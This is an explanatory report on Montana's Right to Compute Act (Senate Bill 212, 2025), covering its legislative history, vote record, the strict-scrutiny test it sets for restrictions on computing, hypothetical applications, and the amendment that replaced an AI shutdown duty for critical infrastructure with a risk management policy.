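# Montana's Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212, 2025): Text and Legislative History

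## How Senate Bill 212 became law

Senate Bill 212 of the 2025 session made Montana the first US state to declare a right to own and use computing technology. The resulting law, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), states that the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression include a fundamental right to own and use "computational resources", a term that covers almost any hardware or software. Any state or local measure that restricts their lawful use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The act also requires an organization that lets certain AI systems control critical infrastructure, such as a dam or an electric substation, to write a risk management policy.

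The bill's only sponsor, Daniel Zolnikov, is a Republican from Billings, and 2025 was his sixth session as a legislator, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). He sat in the House from 2013 to 2020, chaired its energy and technology committee, and entered the Senate in 2023. On his website, he writes of making Montana the most "pro-active technology and privacy rights state in the nation". Murphy (2025) reported that when Zolnikov was a 26-year-old newcomer, he had a mocking "black helicopter award" on his desk because some people likened his privacy proposals to conspiracy theories. A few months later, Edward Snowden exposed the surveillance programs of the National Security Agency.

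The laws that followed mostly limit what the police or a company may do with a person's information. Zolnikov's *Major Legislation Sponsored and Passed* lists a 2013 law requiring a warrant for GPS location records, two 2017 laws requiring warrants for electronic devices and communications, and the Montana Consumer Data Privacy Act of 2023, which passed both chambers without a dissenting vote. With Senate Bill 212, Zolnikov turned to what government may do about a person's machines and programs.

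### A statute with a constitutional test

A right in a statute is weaker than a right in a constitution. Montana's constitution binds the legislature itself, and legislators can amend it only with the votes of two-thirds of their whole number and then the approval of a majority of voters. The Act is an ordinary statute. It needed only a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature to become law, and a later legislature could repeal it or write an exception into another law the same way. *Safeguarding computational liberty in America*, a favorable account from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the Act a "statutory guarantee". In New Hampshire, Representative Keith Ammon sought an amendment to the state constitution in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

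Montana's legislature also found that the right to compute is already part of two guarantees in Article II of the state constitution, on property in section 3 and on expression in section 7. This finding is the legislature's opinion, and courts have the final say on what the constitution means. If Montana's courts agreed, the right would survive a repeal of the Act, but otherwise it would depend on the statute alone.

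The test for restrictions also comes from constitutional law, where it is called strict scrutiny. Courts apply it mainly to laws that limit fundamental rights, such as freedom of speech. The government must prove that its purpose is compelling and that the law restricts no more than the purpose requires. Courts review most laws under a far more lenient test, rational basis review, in which the challenger must show that the law is not reasonably related to any legitimate purpose.

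If a town required a license for anyone running a rack of servers at home, in order to prevent fires, a court applying rational basis review would uphold the rule as long as a reasonable council could think that licensing reduces fires. Under strict scrutiny, the town would have to show that the danger is grave, that licensing actually addresses it, and that a milder measure, such as the ordinary fire code, would not be enough. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by a firm that tracks state legislation, describes strict scrutiny as very difficult to satisfy, which is why supporters want it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington, told Pluribus News that a right to compute "essentially reverses the burden of proof on digital innovators".

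### The Frontier Institute and the drafting request

The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana that also campaigns for cryptocurrency and energy development. Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, was on the institute's board at the time, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*.

It is less clear how much of the wording came from the institute. Boeh (2025), in *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?*, writes that the institute "had a hand in the drafting of the bill". State Policy Network's *Right to compute explained* credits the Act to the work of Tanner Avery and the institute's team. Both sources are allies of the institute and have reason to be generous with credit. The only names on the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), the amendment that the Senate committee took up in February,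 are Zolnikov's and that of a drafter, Jason Mohr. The R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* says that Thierer, the best-known national advocate of the idea, had no part in writing the original bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for state legislators, has since produced one with essentially identical text.

Avery, who directed the institute's Center for New Frontiers, gave Pluribus News two reasons for the bill. One was the number of AI-related bills in the states, more than 600 in 2024 by his count. (The National Conference of State Legislatures tracked 450, according to Murphy's report.) The other was that requirements on those who build and use AI could squelch startups and open-source models, which anyone may download and run. The bill's preamble includes the first concern, stating that governments "increasingly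 propose far-reaching restrictions". It also acknowledges that technology industry leaders see a possible high risk to public health and safety in some applications of powerful computing.

The legislature's staff assigned a drafter on 23 September 2024, the date of the first entry in the official log, so the bill was requested by then. In January 2025, President Trump returned to office and repealed the Biden administration's executive order on AI, and later that month the Chinese model DeepSeek caused a stir. Both events gave opponents of AI regulation new arguments while the bill was pending, but they came too late to have prompted the request. Legal review of the draft began on 13 January, and Zolnikov introduced the bill on 24 January, the day he received the finished text.

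### "Open the door", then restrict

"Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," Zolnikov said in an interview for the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. He contrasted this approach with that of states that, in his view, were trying to ban everything. He also wanted to avoid rules that only large technology companies could afford to follow. He described the result to the House committee as "you have the right to do this thing, except for these things". Desroches reported this remark in *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence*, along with Zolnikov's hope that legislators could get the limits "into code correctly".

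Representative Jill Cohenour, a Democrat, was already sponsoring some of the narrow restrictions in the same session. Her bill on the use of a person's name, image and likeness passed the House 97–1 on the day of the Senate's first floor vote on Senate Bill 212. A second bill dealt with sexually explicit images, real or digitally fabricated, and a third with AI in health insurance decisions. Zolnikov co-sponsored all three, which is fairly good evidence that he meant the second half of the plan. It also shows that Senate Bill 212 did not look like a refusal to regulate AI at this stage.

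Montana's legislature meets only every second year, which helps explain the preference for a broad principle. "You only have one shot to do it and do it right," Zolnikov told Murphy. Murphy's profile also quotes Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, on why general principles age better than rules about particular devices. But the two-year schedule is also an argument against Zolnikov's approach of establishing a general right first and adding narrow restrictions later. The right applies from the first day, while legislators may have to wait two years to restrict a harm that nobody foresaw.

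His public statements emphasized the first step more than the second. While the bill was pending, he told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear mongering". After the signing, he said in westernmt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* that Montana was "protecting freedom and restraining the government", but he did not mention restrictions to follow.

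### From the first hearing to the governor's desk

A Montana bill goes first to a committee of the chamber where it starts. At the hearing, the sponsor explains the bill and the public may testify, according to Montana Free Press's guide to the session. The committee votes later, in what legislators call executive action. The whole chamber then debates the bill and votes on second reading, and votes again on third reading, which is final passage. The other chamber repeats these steps, and its approval is called "concurrence". If it amends the bill, the first chamber has to vote on the changes.

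In 2025, Republicans held 32 of the 50 Senate seats and 58 of the 100 House seats (Olness and Dietrich, *2025 Capitol Tracker*, 2025). The dates and vote totals below come from the action log and roll calls in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Introduction in the Senate | | | |
| 30 January | Hearing, Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations | | | |
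| 25 February | Senate committee passes the bill as amended | 13–0 | | |
| 28 February | Senate, second reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 1 March | Senate, third reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 13 March | Hearing, House Business and Labor | | | |
| 21 March | House committee concurs | 20–0 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| 27 March | House, second reading | 61–39 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
| 28 March | House, third reading | 61–38 | 58–0 | 3–38 |
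| 16 April | Governor Greg Gianforte signs | | | |
| 17 April | Bill receives its chapter number | | | |

The Senate committee made the bill's only amendment, at Zolnikov's request. Among other changes, it replaced a shutdown requirement for AI-run infrastructure with the risk management policy. The House committee concurred without amendment, and the House made no changes, so the bill went straight from third reading to enrolling, the preparation of the final text for signature. The President of the Senate signed that text on 2 April. The Speaker of the House signed it on 8 April, and it went to the governor the same day. The history note to the operative section of the state code, in the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), lists Senate Bill 212 as chapter 150 of the session's laws.

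The log and the press reports do not include the names of witnesses for either hearing. Desroches quotes only Zolnikov from the House committee. Avery and Thierer spoke to reporters in favor of the bill. Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, called the idea "deeply out of touch" and cited polls in which the public wants rules for AI. He also compared it to lawmakers' failure to act in time on social media. Pluribus News, which published these comments, does not report that any of the three attended a hearing in Helena, the state capital.

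### The turn of the House Democrats

Every Democrat who voted on the bill before 27 March voted for it. That day, 39 of the 42 House Democrats voted against it. All eight Democrats on the Business and Labor Committee had supported the bill six days earlier, and since only three Democrats voted yes on the floor, at least five of those eight must have changed sides. The party totals show that opposition was slightly smaller on 28 March because one Democrat was absent. Democrats could not have defeated the bill by themselves, because the 58 Republicans were a majority.

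The written record does not explain the shift in votes. A change in the text cannot explain it, since the House voted on the same bill that all 18 Senate Democrats had voted for. The removal of the shutdown requirement is also unlikely to explain it, because the Senate committee made that change before any of the recorded votes.

A general coolness toward the sponsor doesn't explain the vote either. Katie Sullivan, the leader of the House Democrats, belonged with Zolnikov to an informal "privacy caucus" of legislators from both parties, and in the same session his neural data bill passed the House 100–0 and his update to the consumer privacy law 99–0. The nearest parallel in his own list of votes is the 2023 law protecting cryptocurrency mining, which passed the House 64–35. House members evidently agree with Zolnikov more readily on people's data than on rights to run computers. The nearly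 party-line vote suggests that the Democrats settled on a common position between 21 and 27 March, but no such position, or reason for it, appears in the log or the reports from the session.

### Two conflicting dates

The House Business and Labor Committee held its hearing on the bill on Thursday, 13 March, according to the official log. Desroches, reporting for Yellowstone Public Radio, wrote that Zolnikov appeared before the committee on Wednesday, 19 March, but the log shows no action on the bill that day. Zolnikov may have spoken to the committee again between the hearing and the vote, or the report may have the wrong day. The report is also unreliable on the bill's content, since it describes a mechanism for returning AI systems to human control that the Senate committee had removed three weeks earlier.

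The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to the official log and MultiState, but some sources give 17 April. The later date appears in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), a press release of 21 April from the campaign behind the website RightToCompute.ai. An account on westernmt.news says "Last Thursday", but it shares so many quotations with the release that it hardly counts as an independent source. The confusion probably comes from the announcement. On 17 April, MLex's *Montana Governor Gianforte signs 'Right to Compute' AI bill* (2025), a notice from a regulatory news service, reported that the governor "has signed" the bill, which received its chapter number the same day. The date has a small legal consequence because the Act took effect on approval, so it has been in force since 16 April 2025.

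## What the right covers and the test a restriction must pass

Section 3 of the enrolled Act, now codified as Montana Code Annotated *2-10-204. Right to compute* (2025), sets out the legal test in a single sentence. It covers state and local measures that limit people's freedom to "privately own or make use of" computational resources for "lawful purposes". Such measures must be "demonstrably necessary" and "narrowly tailored" to fulfill a "compelling government interest". Between these parts is a clause about infringing fundamental rights, which can be read as either describing every such restriction or exempting some of them from the test.

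The words "privately own or make use of" protect both people who buy a server and people who rent time on someone else's. "Privately" seems to exclude the government's own equipment. A county can decide which programs its clerks run on county laptops, because it is acting as the owner. A resident's use of a public library computer is a harder case, because the library is both the owner and the regulator.

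### Resources, actions and entities

Section 7 defines computational resources as "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure" that help to compute, or to process, store, transmit, manipulate, control, create, disseminate or use information and data. They may be digital, analog or in "some other form", so the definition, read literally, covers even a filing cabinet, which stores information. The listed examples include hardware, software, sensors, networks, online platforms, cryptography, machine learning and quantum applications. The definition sets no minimum size or power, so it covers a pocket calculator as well as a data center.

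Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-203. Definitions* (2025) defines government action more narrowly, as any "law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" that a government entity enacts and that restricts the "common or intended use" of computational resources by the owner or invitees. The introduced version also listed a "fee". An invitee is someone the owner lets in, here most naturally a customer, employee or guest. A fire code that requires sprinklers in a server room affects a computational resource, but it does not restrict the common use of the servers.

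This definition mentions only use, although section 3 also protects ownership, so a rule requiring people to register a computer when they buy it fits section 3 better than it fits the definition. It is also unclear whose intention matters in "intended use". Almost any use qualifies if it is the owner's, but a person who puts a device to a new purpose has less protection if it is the manufacturer's.

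A government entity is "any unit of state government", including the state itself, counties, cities, towns and political subdivisions, and every branch, department, division and office of state or local government. As written, the definition covers the legislature because it is a branch of state government, though whether one legislature can bind the next is a separate question.

The Act does not cover federal restrictions, and section 6 states that nothing in the Act preempts federal law. Montana had no choice about this, since a state legislature may not contravene a valid act of Congress, as the Montana Legislative Services Division's *Bill Drafting Manual* (2024) reminds drafters. The Act does not cover private rules either. An employer may forbid chatbots at work, and a cloud provider may close a customer's account, because neither is a government entity. Section 5 preserves rights and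 remedies under federal and state intellectual property law. A software company can therefore still get a court order against someone who runs a pirated copy, even though the order comes from a branch of government and restricts the use of software.

### Which interests are compelling

Section 7 defines a compelling government interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that government cannot achieve "through less restrictive means". Saving a town money or reducing its staff's paperwork would be unlikely to qualify. The introduced version limited the interest to public health or safety. The enrolled version has no such limit, although *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), a survey of AI law in many jurisdictions, still includes it in its description of the Act.

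The definition gives four examples. One is ensuring that critical infrastructure controlled by an AI system has a risk management policy. Section 4 of the Act requires this policy, and without the example a company could challenge the requirement as a restriction on its software. Another is action against conduct that "deceives or defrauds the public", regardless of the tool used.

The example on deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio, is more restrictive. It covers protecting individuals, "especially minors", from a person who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content "with actual knowledge of the nature of that material". It does not mention the company whose software produced the material. Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025), testimony on a similar bill from a free-market think tank that supports the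 right to compute, objected that Ohio's list named no actor. It argued that this would permit laws that punish an AI company for what a malicious user does with its model.

The last example is preventing or abating "common law nuisances" from the physical infrastructure of data centers. A nuisance is typically an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land, such as constant fan noise. "Common law" refers to what judges have treated as a nuisance in past cases, so a city council cannot make a data center fit the example merely by declaring it a nuisance. Reason Foundation feared that Ohio's nuisance exception would let hostile local governments justify ordinances against data centers already in operation.

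The list is open-ended because a compelling interest "includes but is not limited to" these examples. A court could accept an unlisted interest, such as preventing deaths or keeping the power grid running, but the government would have to persuade it that the interest is of the highest order. The legislature has already decided this for the listed interests. Taylor Barkley, writing for the James Madison Institute, cites the list as proof that the Act still allows the government to act against deception, fraud, harassment and safety risks. But the list omits harassment and covers only some safety risks, so Barkley's claim depends partly on how readily courts accept unlisted interests.

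The Act makes the requirement of less restrictive means part of its definition of a compelling interest, which is unusual. As a result, an aim that a milder measure could achieve is not compelling at all. This is odd, because the importance of protecting children cannot depend on which bill a legislator proposes. Montana's statute on firearms, Montana Code Annotated's *49-1-210. Right to bear arms protected* (2025), separates the two requirements, so a burden must further a compelling interest and also be the least restrictive means of doing so. The state's religious freedom statute has the same structure.

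In most cases the placement makes little difference, because section 3 requires narrow tailoring anyway. But it creates a problem for the four examples. If fighting fraud is a compelling interest by definition, then it is also an interest that no milder means can achieve, and a town could argue that it need not consider alternatives to its anti-fraud rule. The better answer is that the list establishes only the importance of the purpose, and the town would still have to show that its rule is narrowly tailored to that purpose.

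### What the government has to show

"Demonstrably necessary" requires evidence. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the newsletter Appleseed AI, contrasts this requirement with rational basis review, a lenient test in which a judge may supply a reason the legislature never gave. Under the Act, the government has to identify its purpose and show that the restriction serves it.

Section 3 does not specify who bears the burden of proof. The firearms statute places it on the state, which may not burden the right "unless the state proves" its case. That statute also lets a person raise a violation as a claim or defense in court, while the Act leaves the form of a challenge to general law. In *Planned Parenthood v. State* (2024), a privacy case, the Montana Supreme Court began from the presumption that statutes are constitutional, but strict scrutiny shifted the burden to the state. Because the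 Act uses the vocabulary of strict scrutiny, a court would probably place the burden on the state here too, as MultiState assumes.

Montana's election cases illustrate how demanding "narrowly tailored" can be. According to LexPlug's summary of *Democratic Party v. Jacobsen*, the state's supreme court struck down a ban on paid ballot collection because the state had no evidence of fraud from the practice in Montana and other laws already criminalized the feared misconduct. The court also struck down an end to Election Day voter registration because the change only shifted administrative work and the state had not shown that it was the "least onerous path" to its goals.

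A rule can also fail because it covers too much. CubCloud AI sued Missoula in November 2026 over zoning limits on data centers, and its lawyer argued that the "blanket restrictions" were not tailored to noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). Officials find the standard hard to apply in advance. A Yellowstone County commissioner said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

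### Can government escape the test by making a use unlawful?

The Act protects computing for "lawful purposes", and the legislature decides what is lawful. If a statute banned training large AI models, training one would no longer be lawful, and on a literal reading the Act would no longer protect it. On that reading, the government could avoid the Act's test for restrictions by banning an activity outright.

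The literal reading has some support. The drafting manual endorses the plain meaning rule, which gives words in a statute their ordinary meaning unless the statute defines them. The Act does not define "lawful". A judge may also be reluctant to hold that one statute protects what another forbids.

But this reading leaves section 3 with almost no effect. A permit requirement makes use without a permit unlawful, and an ordinance makes any use that violates it unlawful, yet the definition of government action expressly includes laws, ordinances and permits. Montana Code Annotated's *1-2-101. Role of the judge* (2023) directs judges to prefer, where possible, a reading that gives effect to every provision. A court can do so by deciding whether the purpose would be lawful if the challenged measure did not exist.

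The word "purposes" also supports this reading, because it refers to what people are trying to achieve, which a rule about tools usually doesn't change. A biologist who trains a model to predict the shapes of proteins still has a lawful purpose under a cap on processors. The list of compelling interests also includes action against fraud, which the legislature would have had little reason to include if measures against wrongdoing never had to pass the test.

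Even on this better reading, government can still regulate a good deal. A law against identity theft by any means is hardly a restriction on computers, and someone who runs software to steal identities has no lawful purpose. Supporters want this division, and ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* praises the idea for directing government toward "underlying illegal conduct, not regulation of the technological tool itself". But a law that forbids something only when a person does it with a computer would have to pass the test. For example, if a state allowed human astrologers but banned astrology software, the purpose would be lawful apart from the ban.

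### Does every restriction infringe a fundamental right?

The clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression" follows the description of restrictions on computing. If the clause only describes those restrictions, the test applies to all of them. If it limits the test to restrictions that infringe those rights, a challenger must first show that a particular restriction does so. Read literally, this second reading might require the restriction to infringe both rights, because the clause joins them with "and".

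Grammar favors the broad reading. *That and Which* (2022), an article on legal writing, distinguishes between describing a class already defined and defining a new subclass. A comma followed by "which" normally signals description, as LawProse's *"That" vs. "which"* explains. The singular verb "infringes" also supports the broad reading, because it does not agree with the plural "actions". It makes sense if "which" refers to the whole idea of restricting people's computing, and a clause of that kind comments on the idea without narrowing it.

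Other evidence also supports the broader reading. Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-202. Legislative findings* (2025) calls the right to compute fundamental and applies the same test to "any restrictions" on lawful computing, without the disputed clause. The American Legislative Exchange Council summarizes its nearly identical model act in equally broad terms. Montana's legislature wrote an explicit threshold into another statute, Montana Code Annotated's *27-33-105. Free exercise of religion protected* (2023), which applies only to state action that would "substantially burden" religious exercise. Montana's courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that infringe fundamental constitutional rights, so section 3 would add little if it covered only those laws.

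The limiting reading starts from the rule that judges may not omit what the legislature has inserted. If every restriction infringes, the clause about infringement adds nothing. The enrolled bill's preamble refers to far-reaching restrictions, "some of which may infringe" on constitutional rights, which implies that others do not. Courts in constitutional cases also apply a threshold before strict scrutiny. The Montana Supreme Court's *416 Mont. 44* recounts that the trial court in the election litigation applied strict scrutiny to one voting law after finding that it severely interfered with some young people's right to vote. Without a threshold, even a ban on texting while driving would face strict scrutiny, because it restricts a common use of a phone.

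The broad reading fits the words better, and under it section 3 adds to what the constitution already provides. But a judge worried about the consequences of that reading could reasonably adopt the narrower one. The session's record is of little help, because the tracker by Olness and Dietrich shows no legal note on file for the bill. According to the drafting manual, a drafter "has done a poor job" if the drafter needs the rules of statutory construction to explain a bill's effect.

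### Hypothetical case: a license to train very large AI models

This case and the two after it are hypothetical applications of the text, not rulings, and a judge could disagree at several steps.

A Montana law requiring a license to train any AI model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would set a compute threshold, which sorts models by how much calculation goes into them. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls this method simple but imprecise. It cites two thresholds that governments had adopted, one in the European Union's AI Act and one in the Biden administration's former executive order on AI.

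The license is a permit, so it is a government action. Training large models is the intended use of a cluster of AI chips, and apart from the license requirement, the purpose of the training is lawful. The test applies at once on the broad reading of "which infringes". On the limiting reading, the developer could easily point to its property, but a court might have to decide whether training a model is also a form of expression.

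The state would probably say it wants to prevent a catastrophe, such as an attack with a weapon that a model helped design. That interest is not on the list, but it is easy to regard as one of the highest order, and the preamble's warning about powerful computing supports that view.

Necessity would be harder for the state to show. It would need evidence that models above the line are dangerous and that a Montana license would reduce the danger, even though a developer could train the same model in Idaho. It would also need to explain why milder measures, such as safety tests, security rules or notice of large training runs, would not be enough. Its best reply is that thieves could copy a dangerous model as soon as it exists, so control has to come before training. That is a serious argument for some early safeguard, but not necessarily for a license. The license would probably fail, while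 a duty to test and report would have a better chance.

### Hypothetical case: a label on AI-generated political advertisements

If the state required a visible label on every political advertisement made with AI, campaigns could still use any software they liked, so they would have to argue that the label is a "condition" that restricts the software's use. The argument is plausible, because the purpose of generative software is to make images and text. A law against all deceptive advertisements, whatever tool produced them, might not count as a government action under the Act.

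If the test applies, the "which infringes" clause is unlikely to exclude the label, because the label affects political expression, unless a court also requires an infringement of property. But deception of the public is a listed compelling interest, and the state could present a label as a milder alternative to a ban. It would still need evidence that AI-generated advertisements mislead voters and that existing law does not adequately address the problem.

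The result would then depend on how much the law covers. A law requiring a label on every advertisement made with any use of AI would cover one whose editor used AI to remove background noise, which deceives nobody. A law covering only realistic fabrications of a candidate's words or actions would fit the danger much more closely, and with good evidence it would probably pass the test. Either law would also have to satisfy the First Amendment.

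### Hypothetical case: age verification for a chatbot

In September 2026, Governor Gianforte met students, parents and educators in Billings to discuss safeguards and legislation for minors on social media, according to the State of Montana Newsroom's *Gov. Gianforte outlines priorities to protect kids on social media* (2026). Suppose the legislature went further and required a chatbot company to check every user's government ID and turn away anyone under 18.

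A chatbot is software and a service, and answering questions is its common use. The company is the owner, and its users are probably invitees. Asking for help with algebra is a lawful purpose, and a conversation with a chatbot involves at least the user's own expression. The ID check would therefore have to pass the test on almost any reading, though the limiting reading could again require an effect on property. Barkley regards mandatory identification for internet access as something a right to compute should prevent.

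The state's interest is protecting minors, but the listed example about minors does not quite fit. It concerns a person who knowingly distributes harmful synthetic content, and a company may not actually know what its chatbot tells a particular child. The state could still rely on the open-ended part of the definition, especially if it named a specific harm, such as encouragement of self-harm, and had evidence that chatbots cause it.

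The rule is weakest on tailoring, because it would make every adult give up anonymity and would shut teenagers out of harmless uses along with dangerous ones. A court would want to know why parental controls, or a duty to respond safely to signs of a crisis, could not provide the same protection. The universal check would probably fail. The state could much more easily defend a check that applied only to chatbots offering sexual role-play and kept no copy of the ID, because it would not affect most adults or most homework use.

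## The clause on AI-run infrastructure and the February 2025 amendment

Most of the Act restrains government, but Section 4 puts a duty on those who use AI to run critical infrastructure. The Senate committee's amendment of 25 February 2025 rewrote Section 4 almost completely. It also changed the test for restrictions and the list of government actions.

| Subject | Introduced version | Enrolled version |
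|---|---|---|
| AI systems that trigger the duty | Any that control a facility in whole or in part | Only "critical" ones, with many exclusions |
| Human control | Deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Full shutdown | Deployer must consider disruptions | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Implement, test and review every year; include a fallback and a plan for running without the AI | Develop after deployment; must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework |
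| Federal plans | No provision | Count as compliance |
| Infrastructure example of a compelling interest | Ability to shut down and return to human control | Development of a risk management policy |
| Interests that can justify a restriction | Public health or safety | Protecting the public |
| Government actions | Include a "fee" | "Fee" omitted |

### The original shutdown duty

The duties in section 4 of the introduced version, as printed by the Montana Legislature, reinforced each other. An off switch for a water plant's AI is of little use if the staff no longer know how to set the pumps. A yearly test of the fallback plan would show whether they still know how.

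Some of the wording may have come from California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That bill would have required developers of large AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of ways to halt AI systems, notes that the bill also required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which only one other proposal did. Montana's bill included the same consideration and used "full shutdown" without defining it, as a passage adapted from another bill might, but no record confirms the borrowing. Unlike the California bill, Montana's placed the duty on the AI's user rather than its developer, which makes sense for infrastructure because only the operator of a dam, for example, can put a person back at its controls.

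The idea has since reached Congress, where Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut a system down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so.

### The duty that remains

Montana Code Annotated's *2-10-205. Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) now requires a deployer to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider guidance from a recognized framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

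The deployer must "develop" a policy, meaning write one, but no longer has to test or review it. The section does not expressly require the deployer to follow the policy. "After deploying" sets no deadline, so a company could run the AI for months before writing the policy. A company can "consider" a framework and then reject most of its advice.

The most demanding requirement left is that the policy be "reasonable." The NIST framework recommends having a way to disengage or deactivate a system that is not working as intended. A dam's policy that ignored this advice and left operators no way to take over would be hard to defend as reasonable. Part of the old shutdown duty may therefore survive on paper.

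Under the last sentence of the section, "a plan prepared under federal requirements" counts as compliance, so a utility does not have to write two documents about the same risks. But the sentence does not require the federal plan to mention AI. Read literally, it would let a company rely on an emergency plan written long before it installed the system. A court could avoid that result by reading "a plan" to mean one that deals with the AI's risks.

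### Which facilities and AI systems count

The Act takes its list of critical infrastructure facilities from a 2021 law on trespassing. Montana Code Annotated's *82-1-601. Definitions* (2025) lists 22 kinds, including refineries, electric substations, water treatment plants, mines, prisons, and dams regulated by the state, federal or a tribal government. It also covers these sites during construction and certain fenced or signposted pipelines, tanks and rail facilities.

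Because the list comes from the trespass law, it includes cable television poles but not hospitals or banks, where a failure of AI could also do great harm. Even a village pump station qualifies, because the definition of a facility does not use the term "critical infrastructure," which the statute defines as assets vital to the United States. Legislators can probably change what section 4 covers by amending the trespass law, without mentioning AI. In the same session, the Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) added broadband and wired communications to the list.

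The AI must be "critical", meaning that it was designed and deployed to make a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. The Act does not define a consequential decision, as MultiState pointed out soon after the signing. Laws against algorithmic discrimination also use the term. In Colorado's 2024 AI law, it meant a decision that significantly affects a person's access to things such as jobs, loans or housing. With that meaning, section 4 would almost never apply, because AI that controls substations or refineries does not make such decisions. A court would more likely choose the ordinary meaning, a decision with important effects, because the section would then have some practical effect. The court would still have to separate important decisions from routine ones.

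The exclusions narrow the duty further. A system is not critical if its intended use is to perform a "narrow procedural task", improve finished human work, prepare for an assessment, or detect patterns in decisions. Common software, such as spreadsheets and firewalls, is also exempt. Most of it does not control machinery, but cybersecurity software can. For example, the Act exempts an AI security program that makes the drastic decision to disconnect a substation's control network when it detects an intrusion.

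A separate exclusion for chatbots covers technology that communicates in natural language to provide information, recommendations or other content, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits generating unlawful content. The policy, a set of rules for users, need not mention infrastructure. If a dam operator asks a chatbot with such a policy how far to open a gate and follows the answer, the chatbot is exempt even if its advice determined the decision.

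An AI agent that takes instructions in ordinary language and moves the gate itself is a harder case. The company using it could argue that the agent communicates in natural language and that its commands are "other content", but a court should probably reject this argument because moving a gate is not communication with a user.

The duty falls on the deployer, defined as anyone who "utilizes" the AI system, not on the company that built it. If a dam's owner hires a contractor to run the AI, both arguably use it, and section 4 does not specify which of them must write the policy. The amendment left the definition of "deployer" unchanged.

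### Hypothetical case: an AI system at a dam

Suppose a power company uses AI to set the spillway gates of a state-regulated dam. The system moves the gates based on the water level and the weather forecast, without human approval. If ice blocks a sensor, the system might treat the reservoir as nearly full and release far too much water toward a town.

Under the introduced version, the company would have needed a way to disconnect the AI and give an operator control of the gates within a reasonable time, which would mean minutes if a flood were heading for a town. Before a full shutdown, the operator would have had to consider disruptions, such as a loss of electricity. The company would also have had to plan for running the dam without the AI and test that plan every year, which might have revealed problems such as a night shift without the password for manual control.

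Under the enrolled version, the company could argue that its AI is not critical because matching gates to a water level is a narrow procedural task. That argument is weak if the system weighs forecasts and chooses among options, but stronger if it only keeps the reservoir at a fixed level. If the duty applies, the company needs a reasonable written policy. A good policy would include manual controls and drills, but a company that never installed the controls could still say that it had developed a policy. A company with a federal emergency plan for the dam could also argue that this plan was enough.

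Section 4 does not expressly require the company to keep manual controls, though dam safety rules and the fear of lawsuits would still give it strong reasons to do so.

### A wrong standard and no enforcer

Section 4 cites an "ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard", evidently omitting the last digit of ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for managing AI in an organization. The amendment introduced the error, which remains in the state code. It probably has no legal effect, because a deployer may use any other recognized framework, including ISO/IEC 42001.

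More importantly, under the enrolled text, no agency collects or inspects the policies, and there is no fine for failing to write one. The Act also does not expressly allow anyone to sue. After an accident, victims could try to use a missing policy as evidence of negligence, but they would have to rely on general law.

Other bills of the session were more specific. *Artificial Intelligence Update*, a presentation by O'Connor, chief legal counsel of Montana's labor department, describes Senate Bill 25, on deepfakes in elections. The bill provides for court orders, damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and the state's Commissioner of Political Practices may also enforce it.

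### How the amendment changed the test for restrictions

The amendment gave state and local governments more room to restrict computing by letting them cite aims other than public health or safety, such as protecting people's savings, privacy or elections. It also removed an oddity in the introduced version, which listed action against fraud as a health or safety interest even though most fraud threatens neither.

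Cohenour's bill on name, voice and likeness shows the practical difference. According to O'Connor, it makes people liable for distributing software when they know its primary purpose is to produce unauthorized likenesses for commercial use. The Act's deepfake example does not cover people who distribute tools, so the state would need an interest outside the list to defend this rule. The introduced wording would have made the state's case much harder, because a singer whose voice appears in an advertisement without permission loses money and control, but usually not health or safety.

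The new infrastructure example has the opposite effect. The introduced version treated the ability to return an AI-run facility to human control as a compelling interest by definition. If a county now required an off switch for AI at water plants, it could not rely on the list and would have to prove that its aim was important. It would have a good argument, because a failing water plant endangers lives.

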